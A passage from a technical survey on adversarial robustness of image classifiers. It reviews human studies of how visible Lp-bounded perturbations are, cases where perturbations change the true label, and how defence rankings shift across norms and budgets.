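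They ranked the measures by how much each one varied across all the just noticeable images of a photograph. The pixel 3-norm varied least. Converting the median thresholds for four of the panda patterns into different norms shows why.

| Norm | 288 red values, scattered | 288 values in three colours, scattered | Rectangle of 30,603 values | All 268,203 values | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
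| ℓ1 | 16,560 | 8,928 | 183,618 | 2,547,929 | 285 |
| ℓ2 | 976 | 526 | 1,050 | 4,920 | 9.4 |
| ℓ3 | 380 | 205 | 188 | 613 | 3.3 |
| ℓ∞ | 57.5 | 31 | 6 | 9.5 | 9.6 |

The ℓ1 norm gives too much weight to faint changes spread over the whole picture, while ℓ∞ does not measure how far a change spreads. The 3-norm is a compromise, but detection thresholds measured in it still differ by a factor of more than three on a single photograph.

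The ranking also depends on how the researchers put the measures on a common scale. They divided each measure's spread by the distance it gives between the photograph and an all-black image. A measure can therefore score well just because noticeable changes are a small fraction of that distance. They also left out the trials in which people gave up, which were common for the single-value patterns. The 3-norm is the best of the measures they tried by this criterion, but that is a weak reason to adopt it as a budget.

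The table also shows that an ℓ2 budget can exclude large changes that people don't notice. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the full pattern had an ℓ2 length of 19.3 when the median participant noticed it, compared with the reference ImageNet budget of 3.0. These photographs are somewhat larger than the usual ImageNet input, but that explains only a small part of the gap. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed could use changes far larger than the benchmark allows, provided some of them fool the classifier.

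### Two other ways to ask people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) had already questioned the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Their participants categorised altered thumbnails from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and could put two versions of an image into different categories even though both were equally far from the original. Sen and colleagues object that this test covers only three norms and requires the experimenter to fix a distance in advance. The test also doesn't measure when people first notice a change, which in a normal-sized photograph is usually well before they would call the object by another name.

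Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed people pairs of images, each made up of an ImageNet photograph and an altered version of it. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and the other image for a second, and then answered "same" or "different". The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They also included identical pairs, which participants called different 4.1% of the time.

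They tested seven attacks at three budgets each. Five were an ℓ∞ attack, an ℓ2 attack, one that alters the frequency components used in JPEG compression, one that slightly warps the image, and one that shifts its colours. The other two, PPGD and LPA, limit the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images. The table gives the share of pairs of original and altered images that people called different.

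| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| ℓ2 (2.4, 4.7, 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested which distance best predicted these percentages. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, and without the weights fitted to human judgements, had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Even LPIPS computed with an untrained network predicted people's answers better than ℓ2 did.

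The correlation uses averages over groups of image pairs, so it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict which of two individual pictures looks more altered. Attacks with the same LPIPS budget can also differ in how visible they are. At a budget of 0.5, people noticed 27% of LPA's changes but only 9% of PPGD's. Part of that gap may arise because an attack does not always use its whole budget.

### Why the verdicts on network features differ

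Sen and colleagues found that network features fit human thresholds badly, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a good fit. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

Sen and colleagues measured distance using only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, which summarises the image for classification. LPIPS also compares earlier layers, which keep more detail about edges, colours and positions.

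Sen and colleagues also built their two adversarial patterns to fool Inception V3 and then measured them with Inception V3's own features. Such an attack searches for changes that move the network's output as much as possible, so it is likely to produce large feature distances for changes that people barely see. Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks targeted separately trained classifiers, not the AlexNet that measured the distance, so their result is less reassuring about an attacker who targets the distance network itself.

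The experiments also used different perturbations. Warping and recolouring can change many pixel values while leaving the picture looking natural, which puts ℓ2 at a disadvantage. Most of Sen and colleagues' patterns were dots and rectangles, which no ordinary attack would produce.

The two teams also set different standards. Sen and colleagues asked whether a measure gives the same value to all just noticeable changes. A measure that gives one kind of just noticeable change twice the value of another fails that test, but it could still correlate strongly with visibility across attacks and budgets, because larger budgets generally produce both larger distances and more detections. The two findings are compatible because LPIPS can be a better guide than ℓ2 to what people notice without measuring it accurately.

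### How visible is 8/255?

More recent studies have measured how often people detect ℓ∞ attacks at particular budgets. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds, one at a time, and asked whether each had been altered. Each person judged 50 images, which showed ten birds in their original form and at budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes. They detected most of the changes at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255.

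Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful. However, their participants had help from seeing examples of altered images beforehand, and because each bird appeared in five versions, they could compare a picture with one they remembered. Four out of five images were altered, and someone who called every image altered would have had a 100% detection rate at every budget. The detection rates therefore mean little without the false alarm rate on the originals, which Redgrave and Czajka plot alongside them.

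In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied perturbations that people can add to their own photographs to stop others from training an image generator to imitate their faces. The researchers showed 26 volunteers an original face and its altered version side by side, and asked whether the first was altered, the second was altered, or the two were the same. The volunteers picked the altered image 35% of the time at a budget of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255, with 780 judgements at each budget.

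Xu and colleagues conclude that changes at 4/255 are invisible because the volunteers' score of 35% is close to the one in three expected from random answers. But every pair contained an altered image, so "the same" was never correct, and volunteers who saw no difference and said so would have scored 0%. The 35% may therefore include some real detections, and only a breakdown of the wrong answers could show how many.

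In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two studies of attacks on AI systems that answer questions about images. In one, participants saw 25 altered and 25 original images in random order. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. They also mistook 2% of the originals for altered images at 16/255 and 6.9% at 8/255.

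The four detection rates at 8/255 are far apart.

| Study | Images | What participants saw | Detected at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Photographs | One image at a time, half of them altered | 27.4% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | Original and altered image in turn, one second each | 39% |
| Xu and colleagues | Faces | Original and altered image side by side | 60.8% |
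| Redgrave and Czajka | Birds | One image at a time, four in five altered | Over 80% |

Both the lowest and the highest rates come from studies that showed one image at a time, although seeing the original should make a change easier to spot. Other differences evidently matter at least as much, such as the attack, the subject of the photographs, the time allowed and the number of altered images. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, nobody can tell from them how much seeing the original helps. Sen and colleagues name access to the originals as a limit of their own experiment, since someone inspecting images in practice may never see them.

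Viewing conditions also add uncertainty. Participants in online experiments use their own screens, and a faint pattern may disappear on a dim display or from further away. Sen and colleagues' participants all used a computer or tablet, but experimenters don't control brightness or viewing distance in people's homes. All of these studies asked people to look for changes, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be among people with no reason to be suspicious.

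The studies in the table also used larger photographs than those in CIFAR-10, so they don't show how visible an 8/255 perturbation is on CIFAR-10 images, where benchmarks use it most.

### The same budget, four attacks

Zhao and colleagues' other study compared four attacks at the same ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

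| Attack | Share of its images picked |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

Each participant had to pick half the images, so the four percentages must average 50% however visible the changes were, and they can't be read as ordinary detection rates. If AnyAttack were replaced by something subtler, the other three percentages would probably rise. The result does show which attacks stood out, and that perturbations under the same ℓ∞ budget can look very different.

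The ℓ2 norm doesn't fully explain the order either. SSA-CWA's perturbations had a slightly larger average ℓ2 norm than AnyAttack's (0.060 against 0.057 on the researchers' scale), but participants picked them much less often. M-Attack-V2's perturbations were larger than M-Attack's (0.044 against 0.036), but participants picked the two almost equally often. The location and appearance of the changes must matter as well as their size.

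### Setting budgets by visibility

Researchers could choose a human detection rate and find the ε that produces it under each metric, instead of setting ε for each norm by convention. Scores at those budgets would then measure robustness to attacks that people notice about equally often.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' data, people noticed 11% of ℓ∞ changes at 4/255, the reference ImageNet budget for ℓ∞. They noticed 12% of ℓ2 changes at 4.7 and 8% at a smaller budget, and the reference ℓ2 budget lies between those two. The two reference budgets were therefore about equally visible in this task. However, these rates are close to the 4.1% for identical pairs, so people might notice one kind of change more often than the other if they had longer to look.

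Matching budgets by detection rate takes finer steps between budgets than the study used. Laidlaw and colleagues describe budgets with the same label as similarly perceptible, but detection rates at the medium budgets ranged from 9% for PPGD to 42% for recolouring. The small recolouring budget, at 14%, would have been a closer match for most of the other attacks' medium budgets. A classifier could look weaker against recolouring than against ℓ∞ attacks partly because the recolouring attacker is allowed to make more visible changes.

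In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) calibrated perturbation budgets for an attacker who controls a ballot printer. The attacker could add faint marks to an empty bubble so that a classifier reads it as filled, but the voter must not notice them. The team compared six attacks based on different norms. Six experts chose separate ε values for each norm, which avoids assuming that the same ε is equally visible in all of them.

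We can't estimate from six experts how many voters would notice a mark. Even if six randomly chosen people all missed it, the true detection rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. Far more people would also see the marks in an election. If 5,000 voters received altered ballots and 1% noticed something odd, 50 people might complain. Voters have no original ballot for comparison, but they could still notice a mark because they know what an empty bubble should look like.

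Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 altered images. They found that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks worked best on digital images, while ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks worked best after printing, depending on the classifier. Printing can also change how a perturbation looks to people, so an ε chosen on a screen may be too large or too small on paper.

Another approach drops the perturbation budget and has a person guide the attack. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) used a search algorithm that generates at most 20 altered images at a time and requires only a selection of the best ones. A participant picks those that look closest to the original, and the algorithm uses them to produce new candidates. About ten rounds were enough to find an image that the classifier misclassified.

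Salamati and colleagues found that people made similar choices, which could differ from a ranking by ℓ1 size. The method also found errors in networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ attacks. But it only ranks images, and a person can choose the closest of 20 even when all 20 look obviously altered. Without a threshold, the method doesn't define a set of permitted perturbations, so it can't produce a robust accuracy to compare with the usual ones.

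Even a well-calibrated ε accounts only for the perturbations shown to participants, but the threat model also includes perturbations that no attack in the study produced. In Sen and colleagues' cat photograph, the median participant noticed the large rectangle at an ℓ∞ size of 12 and the scattered red dots at 62. A budget just below 12 excludes rectangles that most people would notice, but it also excludes dots up to five times as strong that most would miss. If some of those dots fool the classifier, its robustness score overstates how well it resists unnoticed changes. A budget of 60 would include those dots, but also rectangles that almost anyone would see.

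## Experiments on whether a permitted perturbation changes the true label

A visible perturbation does not necessarily change the true label, because people can notice that a picture of a frog has been altered and still see a frog. Robust accuracy is calculated as if no permitted perturbation changes the label. If one does turn the frog into a bird, the classifier is still marked correct only if it answers "frog".

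### A stable answer can be wrong

Suppose a classifier of MNIST digits begins by rounding every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.4. An attacker takes a white 1 on a black background, dims its stroke to 0.6 and draws the missing strokes of a 4 at 0.4. People now see a grey 4. Rounding turns 0.6 back into 1 and 0.4 back into 0, so the rest of the classifier receives the original digit and outputs "1". *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) uses a classifier of this kind to show how a model can have high ℓ∞ robustness and still make obvious mistakes.

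A benchmark counts the answer "1" as a pass and would count "4" as a failure. It measures whether the answer is stable, which is a different property from being correct:

- stable: f(x + δ) = y for every permitted δ
- correct: f(x + δ) = O(x + δ) for every permitted δ that leaves a recognisable digit

Here y is the original label and O(x + δ) is the label people would give the altered image. The two conditions are equivalent when no permitted perturbation changes the label people would give.

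In an invariance-based adversarial example, unlike an ordinary one, the true label changes to another class and the classifier's output stays the same.

### Digits that change within the budget

Jacobsen and colleagues built candidates for such examples without using any classifier. For each test digit, their program applied small rotations, shifts and other distortions to the training digits of other classes and found the closest match. Under ℓ∞, it then moved every pixel towards that match by at most 0.3. Under ℓ0, it grouped the pixels that differed substantially into clusters, tried changing every combination of clusters, and used a generative model to pick the most plausible result. This changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

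Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. They were unanimous and correct on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. Of the 100 ℓ0 images, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label for 48 and on the original label for 34, with no consensus on the other 18. The ℓ∞ attack was weaker, with a new label for 14 images and the old one for 74. (The paper also gives success rates of 55% and 21%, which may count every image whose most common label had changed.)

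The researchers tested six classifiers on the images that had changed label. They published the comparison again, with some different figures, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Where the two papers differ, the table gives the 2019 figure first.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 budget of 25 | Agreement with people, ℓ0 images | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ images |
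|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 54%, then 80% | 0% | 0%, then 33% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 0%, then 14% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 0%, then 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |

ABS compares an image with a generative model of each digit. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels, and ℓ0 Sparse uses a sparse Fourier transform.

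Jacobsen and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that more norm-robust models agree with people less often. Two of the defended classifiers agreed with people slightly more often than the undefended one on the ℓ0 images, and on the ℓ∞ images the undefended one also scored 0%, so no defence could do worse. The 2020 figures support the conclusion more strongly, because every defended classifier agrees with people less often than the undefended one. Even there, agreement does not always fall as robustness rises, since Binary-ABS is the most robust under ℓ0 but does not have the lowest agreement. The ℓ∞ column also rests on only about 21 images, so a single image changes the result by about 5 percentage points.

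Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence by adversarially training one network design at ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.4, varying only the budget. Larger training budgets raised robust accuracy at 0.3 from 0% to 93% but lowered agreement with people on the relabelled digits. Robust accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training budget, with the network trained at 0.3 scoring 92% at that budget and 7% at 0.4. The lower agreement with people extended beyond the training budget, as a network trained at only 0.2 agreed with them less often than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

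One of the researchers also edited test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the perturbation budget. People gave a new label to 26% of these digits at a budget of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, compared with 21% and 37% of the digits edited by the program.

These rates limit the robust accuracy of a classifier that always gives the human label. When a perturbation within the budget changes the human label, the classifier changes its answer too, and the benchmark counts that as a failure. If the hand-edited digits are typical, this classifier could score at most about 74% at 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. The ℓ∞-trained network in the table scores 92% at 0.3, which under the same assumption is higher than a classifier that always agrees with people could score.

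Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network whose robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 is proven to be at least 87%. The proof is valid, but it concerns whether the network's predictions stay the same when an image is perturbed. On the 100 images their program had altered at that budget, the network kept the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A classifier that always kept the original label would have agreed with people just as often, because people had relabelled 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

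### Why a better budget is not enough

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of image x. If a classifier labels x correctly and keeps that label for every perturbation up to some size larger than ε*(x), it must misclassify an image whose true label has changed. If it keeps the label only up to ε*(x), it avoids this mistake but may still change its prediction under larger perturbations that preserve the true label, such as a one-pixel shift. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity.

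Only the mistake from excessive invariance is inevitable. A classifier that agreed with people on every input would make neither kind of mistake, but requiring stability within a fixed-size ball is not enough to produce such a classifier.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a metric aligned with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They call a metric aligned if, for any image x, every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. With such a metric, one could classify new images without error by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned metric, in which the distance between two images is 0 if they have the same label and 1 otherwise.

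The theorem rules out a ready-made metric that permits every harmless change and no harmful one, but it still allows a safe budget. A budget is safe if the ball around each test image contains no other class, and a small enough ℓp ball meets that condition. Alignment is stricter because it requires every picture of a frog to be closer to every other picture of a frog than to any picture of a ship.

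A network can keep the same prediction when the true label changes and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a task in which the sign of one feature, equal to +0.5 or −0.5, determines the true label. A second feature, equal to +1 or −1, is nearly unrelated to the label in general but matches it about 95% of the time in the cleaned-up data that researchers collect. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of about 95% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99. Yet a change of just over 0.5 to the first feature reverses the true label, so an attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input.

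MNIST may contain features like this. Its digits are centred and straightened, and the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, which is presumably much less true of handwriting in general. Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits should make such shortcuts less useful. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large perturbations still agreed less often than an undefended network.

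### Photographs

The MNIST budgets are roughly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the digit experiments can't show whether labels change at the budgets used for photographs. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses the customary 8/255 for most datasets but 3/255 for the greyscale medical images of TissueMNIST, partly to avoid changing their true labels.

Whether a perturbation budget appears to preserve the true label depends on which network is used to generate the perturbations. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs of animals by attacking either an ordinary network or adversarially trained ones of the same design. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, the ordinary network's perturbations hardly affected people's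 answers, while those from a network trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of them. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% expected by chance. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

A budget of 30 is ten times the ImageNet reference budget, so these results don't show that benchmark attacks change labels. But if Gaziv and colleagues had used only the ordinary network, they would have concluded that no perturbation within that budget changes the label. Their results suggest that benchmark attacks will change labels more often as classifiers become more robust.

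Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for label changes at the CIFAR-10 reference budget, ℓ∞ 8/255. They trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record in 2024. AutoAttack fooled it on the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these 2,629 altered images and rated their confidence. The three people then labelled the originals.

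On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that they would also have correctly labelled all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole test set. The team had also extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with more computation and better training data, and that curve levelled off near 90%. The match is suggestive, but the human estimate relies on pictures made to fool a particular network, and the extrapolated limit is a forecast for networks far larger than any the team trained.

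They also counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong label, and in the rest no object was clear. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The estimate of 90% could be wrong in either direction. It relies on only three labellers, all from the research team. Their accuracy on the original pictures implies that they misread more than a tenth of them, so some of the "invalid" pictures may have been hard to recognise before they were altered. But AutoAttack was searching for pictures that fool the network. An attacker trying to fool people within the same budget might change how they label many more pictures, which would put the ceiling below 90%.

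### A dispute about one defence

Further examples at 8/255 come from an argument about the defence proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The defence feeds a network several resolutions of the same image and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. The paper reported that, without adversarial training, it reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Attacks on the defence often produced changes people could interpret, such as features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that a model with this property will also be robust.

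Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. An early version put the defence's accuracy near zero, but its attack contained an error, which Fort (2025) documented in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255.

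Zhang and colleagues fixed the error and attacked the defence again on 100 test images from each dataset. Robust accuracy still fell from the 62% measured with AutoAttack to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort's preliminary figure for a larger version of the defence is over 20% on CIFAR-100, less than half the original claim.

Fort also noticed that some successful attacks within 8/255 seemed to change what people saw. He showed a lecture audience two examples, a house that the model now classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, and most of the audience agreed with the model. Fort selected both pictures, the audience chose from a short list of answers, and no vote count was reported. The demonstration shows that such pictures can exist at 8/255, but not how common they are.

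Changed labels are unlikely to explain the defence's collapse. They would have to explain a drop of 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10, whereas invalid pictures made up 7% of the test set in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because that study attacked a different network. Zhang and colleagues also found that the defence's way of combining predictions hid useful gradients from the attack, and that only some of their successful perturbations looked interpretable.

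### Agreement with people outside the ball

Robustness within a ball might still bring a classifier's class boundaries closer to people's in general. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with 1,008 synthetic images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' answers. The four classifiers used to make the images each matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, but an individual classifier could have scored well above that, and none did.

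The results for 17 other adversarially robust classifiers, which played no part in making the images, are easier to interpret. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. Because all 17 were robust models, it is unknown from this study whether ordinary classifiers would have agreed with people more or less often.

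Ordinary networks can also be too stable. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images by an ℓ2 distance of about 16, about 32 times the reference budget, choosing changes that kept the network's answer the same. The network remained 100% correct by the original labels, with almost complete confidence. A separately trained network recognised only 49% of the same images, and a pilot with five people also found a gap. Adversarial training did not prevent the effect. The altered images become noise rather than another object, so they have no new true label. However, they suggest that excessive stability at large distances is not just a by-product of training for robustness.

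### Which way the error runs

Robustness tests score predictions against the original label. When a permitted perturbation changes the true label, the score therefore understates the useful robustness of a classifier that correctly switches to the new label and overstates that of a classifier that keeps the old one.

For the MNIST network with the proof, overstatement is the larger error, since it disagreed with people on most of the hand-edited digits.

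For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues examined only the pictures that the benchmark had counted as failures, so they measured only how much the benchmark understates robustness. Their corrected score of 79.49% may still be too high. AutoAttack stops working on a picture once it has fooled the network, so another perturbation that preserves the true label might have fooled the network on some of the 727 excluded pictures.

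Nobody in that study checked whether a permitted perturbation could change the true label of any of the 7,371 pictures counted as passes. If such perturbations could change the true labels of a tenth of them while the network kept its old answers, about 737 passes would become errors, slightly more than the 727 failures that the correction removes. The network's useful robustness could therefore be higher or lower than the benchmark's 73.71%.

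## The same classifiers under different norms and budgets

RobustBench has separate lists for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and developers submit a network to the list for the norm they trained it on. The best CIFAR-10 scores are 73.71% under ℓ∞ and 84.97% under ℓ2, but they belong to different networks, so they don't show how one network's score changes with the norm. Scionis and colleagues tested this by attacking 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet. They attacked each one under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, whatever norm its developers had trained it on.

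### Tracing a whole curve

AutoAttack tests one ε at a time. Scionis and colleagues instead used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. One of these, a modified PGD, uses an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary as its initial budget and takes a step within it. If the step fools the classifier, the attack shrinks the budget; otherwise, it enlarges the budget. After at most 1,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network), it returns the smallest successful perturbation found.

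Let d(x) be the size of that perturbation for image x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier misclassifies the unperturbed image. A single run on 1,000 images gives a whole robustness curve, because we can count the images with d(x) > ε at every ε.

The true smallest size may be smaller than d(x) but never larger, so the estimated curve, like any score from an attack, is an upper bound on the true curve. Running more attacks and keeping the smallest size for each image can lower the curve but never raise it.

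Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* (2023), found that different algorithms and loss functions produce perturbations of different sparsity under the same norm, so one attack may find errors that another misses. For each norm, Scionis and colleagues combined at most three algorithms from a pool of seven, adding queries wherever they lowered the curves most. They chose the mix on 17 of the defences and checked it on the other 13.

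With 12,000 queries per image, the mix gave a score at least as low as AutoAttack's at the reference budget for 29 of the 30 defences under ℓ2, 20 under ℓ1 and 13 under ℓ∞. The largest gap was under ℓ2, for an ImageNet model that scored 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with the mix. Both figures are upper bounds, so the lower one is the better estimate. Under ℓ∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. The mix contains only gradient-based attacks, so it would do badly against a defence that masks its gradients.

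Testing robustness with a short attack can't replace testing it with a long one. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tested 42 image encoders against ℓ2 PGD attacks of 10 and 200 steps. The share of images that survived the 10-step attack had almost no rank correlation (−0.006) with how far the score fell under the 200-step attack.

Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established rival's after 12,000, because extra queries can only lower a curve. They give an example under ℓ∞ and conclude that the rejected defence is less robust at every perturbation size. This conclusion is a little too strong because, although the full test would certainly rank the new defence lower, the rival's true curve could also be lower than its estimate.

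### One network, three scores

The table gives AutoAttack scores for seven of the defences at the reference budgets, under the codes that Scionis and colleagues assigned.

| Defence | Trained for | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (CIFAR-10) | ℓ∞ | 10.3% | 70.9% | 67.8% |
| C8 (CIFAR-10) | ℓ1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| C10 (CIFAR-10) | ℓ∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| C11 (CIFAR-10) | ℓ2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
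| C16 (CIFAR-10) | ℓ0 | 0.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| I1 (ImageNet) | ℓ∞ | 8.6% | 6.5% | 45.2% |
| I2 (ImageNet) | ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 27.5% | 46.0% |

C4 is a network by Cui and colleagues, and C8 is by Jiang and colleagues. C4's score is consistent with the 67.73% that Croce and colleagues list for the Cui network, a WideResNet-28-10. C4 scores 32 percentage points higher than C8 under ℓ∞ but 42 points lower under ℓ1. This reversal is possible because neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the ℓ1 ball contains the other.

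C10 and C11 are both ResNet-18 networks by Rade and colleagues, but they were trained under different norms. C10 performs better under ℓ∞, while C11 performs better under the other two norms. C16, by Zhong and colleagues, has the best overall result of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences under ℓ0, but almost no robustness at the other reference budgets.

The differences between the two ImageNet models are harder to explain by training norm, because both were trained for ℓ∞. I1 is by Chen and colleagues, whose only ImageNet entry on RobustBench is a WideResNet-50-2, a convolutional network. I2 is by Debenedetti and colleagues, who used XCiT, a kind of vision transformer. The models' scores differ by eight images in 1,000 under ℓ∞, which could easily be chance, but by 210 under ℓ2 and 274 under ℓ1. The stronger mix of attacks lowers their ℓ2 scores to 4.8% and 25.6%, so the contrast does not come from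 a weakness in AutoAttack.

All ten ImageNet models were trained for ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, five of them score between 20.3% and 34.3%, and the other five score 6.5% or less. Judging by the architectures listed on RobustBench, the higher-scoring models are transformers and ConvNeXts (a newer type of convolutional network), and the lower-scoring ones are ResNets. The architecture may not be the cause of the gap, because the newer networks were also trained differently.

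Among the 17 CIFAR-10 defences whose scores aren't close to zero throughout, those that do well under ℓ∞ tend to do badly under ℓ1. The rank correlation between the published ℓ∞ and ℓ1 scores is −0.64, where 1 would mean the same order under both norms and −1 the reverse order.

Most of that reflects the mixture of training norms. Among the 11 defences trained for ℓ∞ alone, the correlation between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 orders is 0.14, so the ℓ∞ order is a poor predictor of the ℓ1 order, but the two are not reversed. For the same 11 defences, the correlation between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 orders is 0.70. For the ImageNet models, the ℓ∞ order correlates at 0.78 with the ℓ2 order and 0.76 with the ℓ1 order. The ℓ∞ list therefore predicts the order of the ImageNet models under other norms fairly well, but not the gaps between them.

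### Moving the budget within one norm

Rankings can also change when the norm stays fixed and ε varies. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues compared 16 defences using curves of accuracy against ε. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate under attack than one trained with the original method at ε = 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. They strongly advised researchers to report such curves.

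The reversal happened at a budget of 0.15, which is very large compared with the reference budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. An iterative attack fooled the first network on half of the images with perturbations no larger than 0.037, and the second with perturbations no larger than 0.030. At 0.15, the ranking therefore depended on a minority of the images.

Scionis and colleagues re-ranked their defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets per norm. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking across these budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places.

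These counts ignore how far apart the scores are. At the ℓ2 reference budget, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences score between 58.4% and 77.1%, and the other three score 7.4% or less. The defence in eighth place is 3.1 points ahead of the one in thirteenth. With 1,000 test images, the margin of error on a single score is about ±3 points, so a change of five places in the middle of the list may mean very little.

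Scores also bunch together at the smallest and largest budgets. At ε = 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, which lies between 88.0% and 95.7% for every robust network on RobustBench's ℓ2 list. At very large budgets, nearly every score approaches zero, and the ranking depends on a few images.

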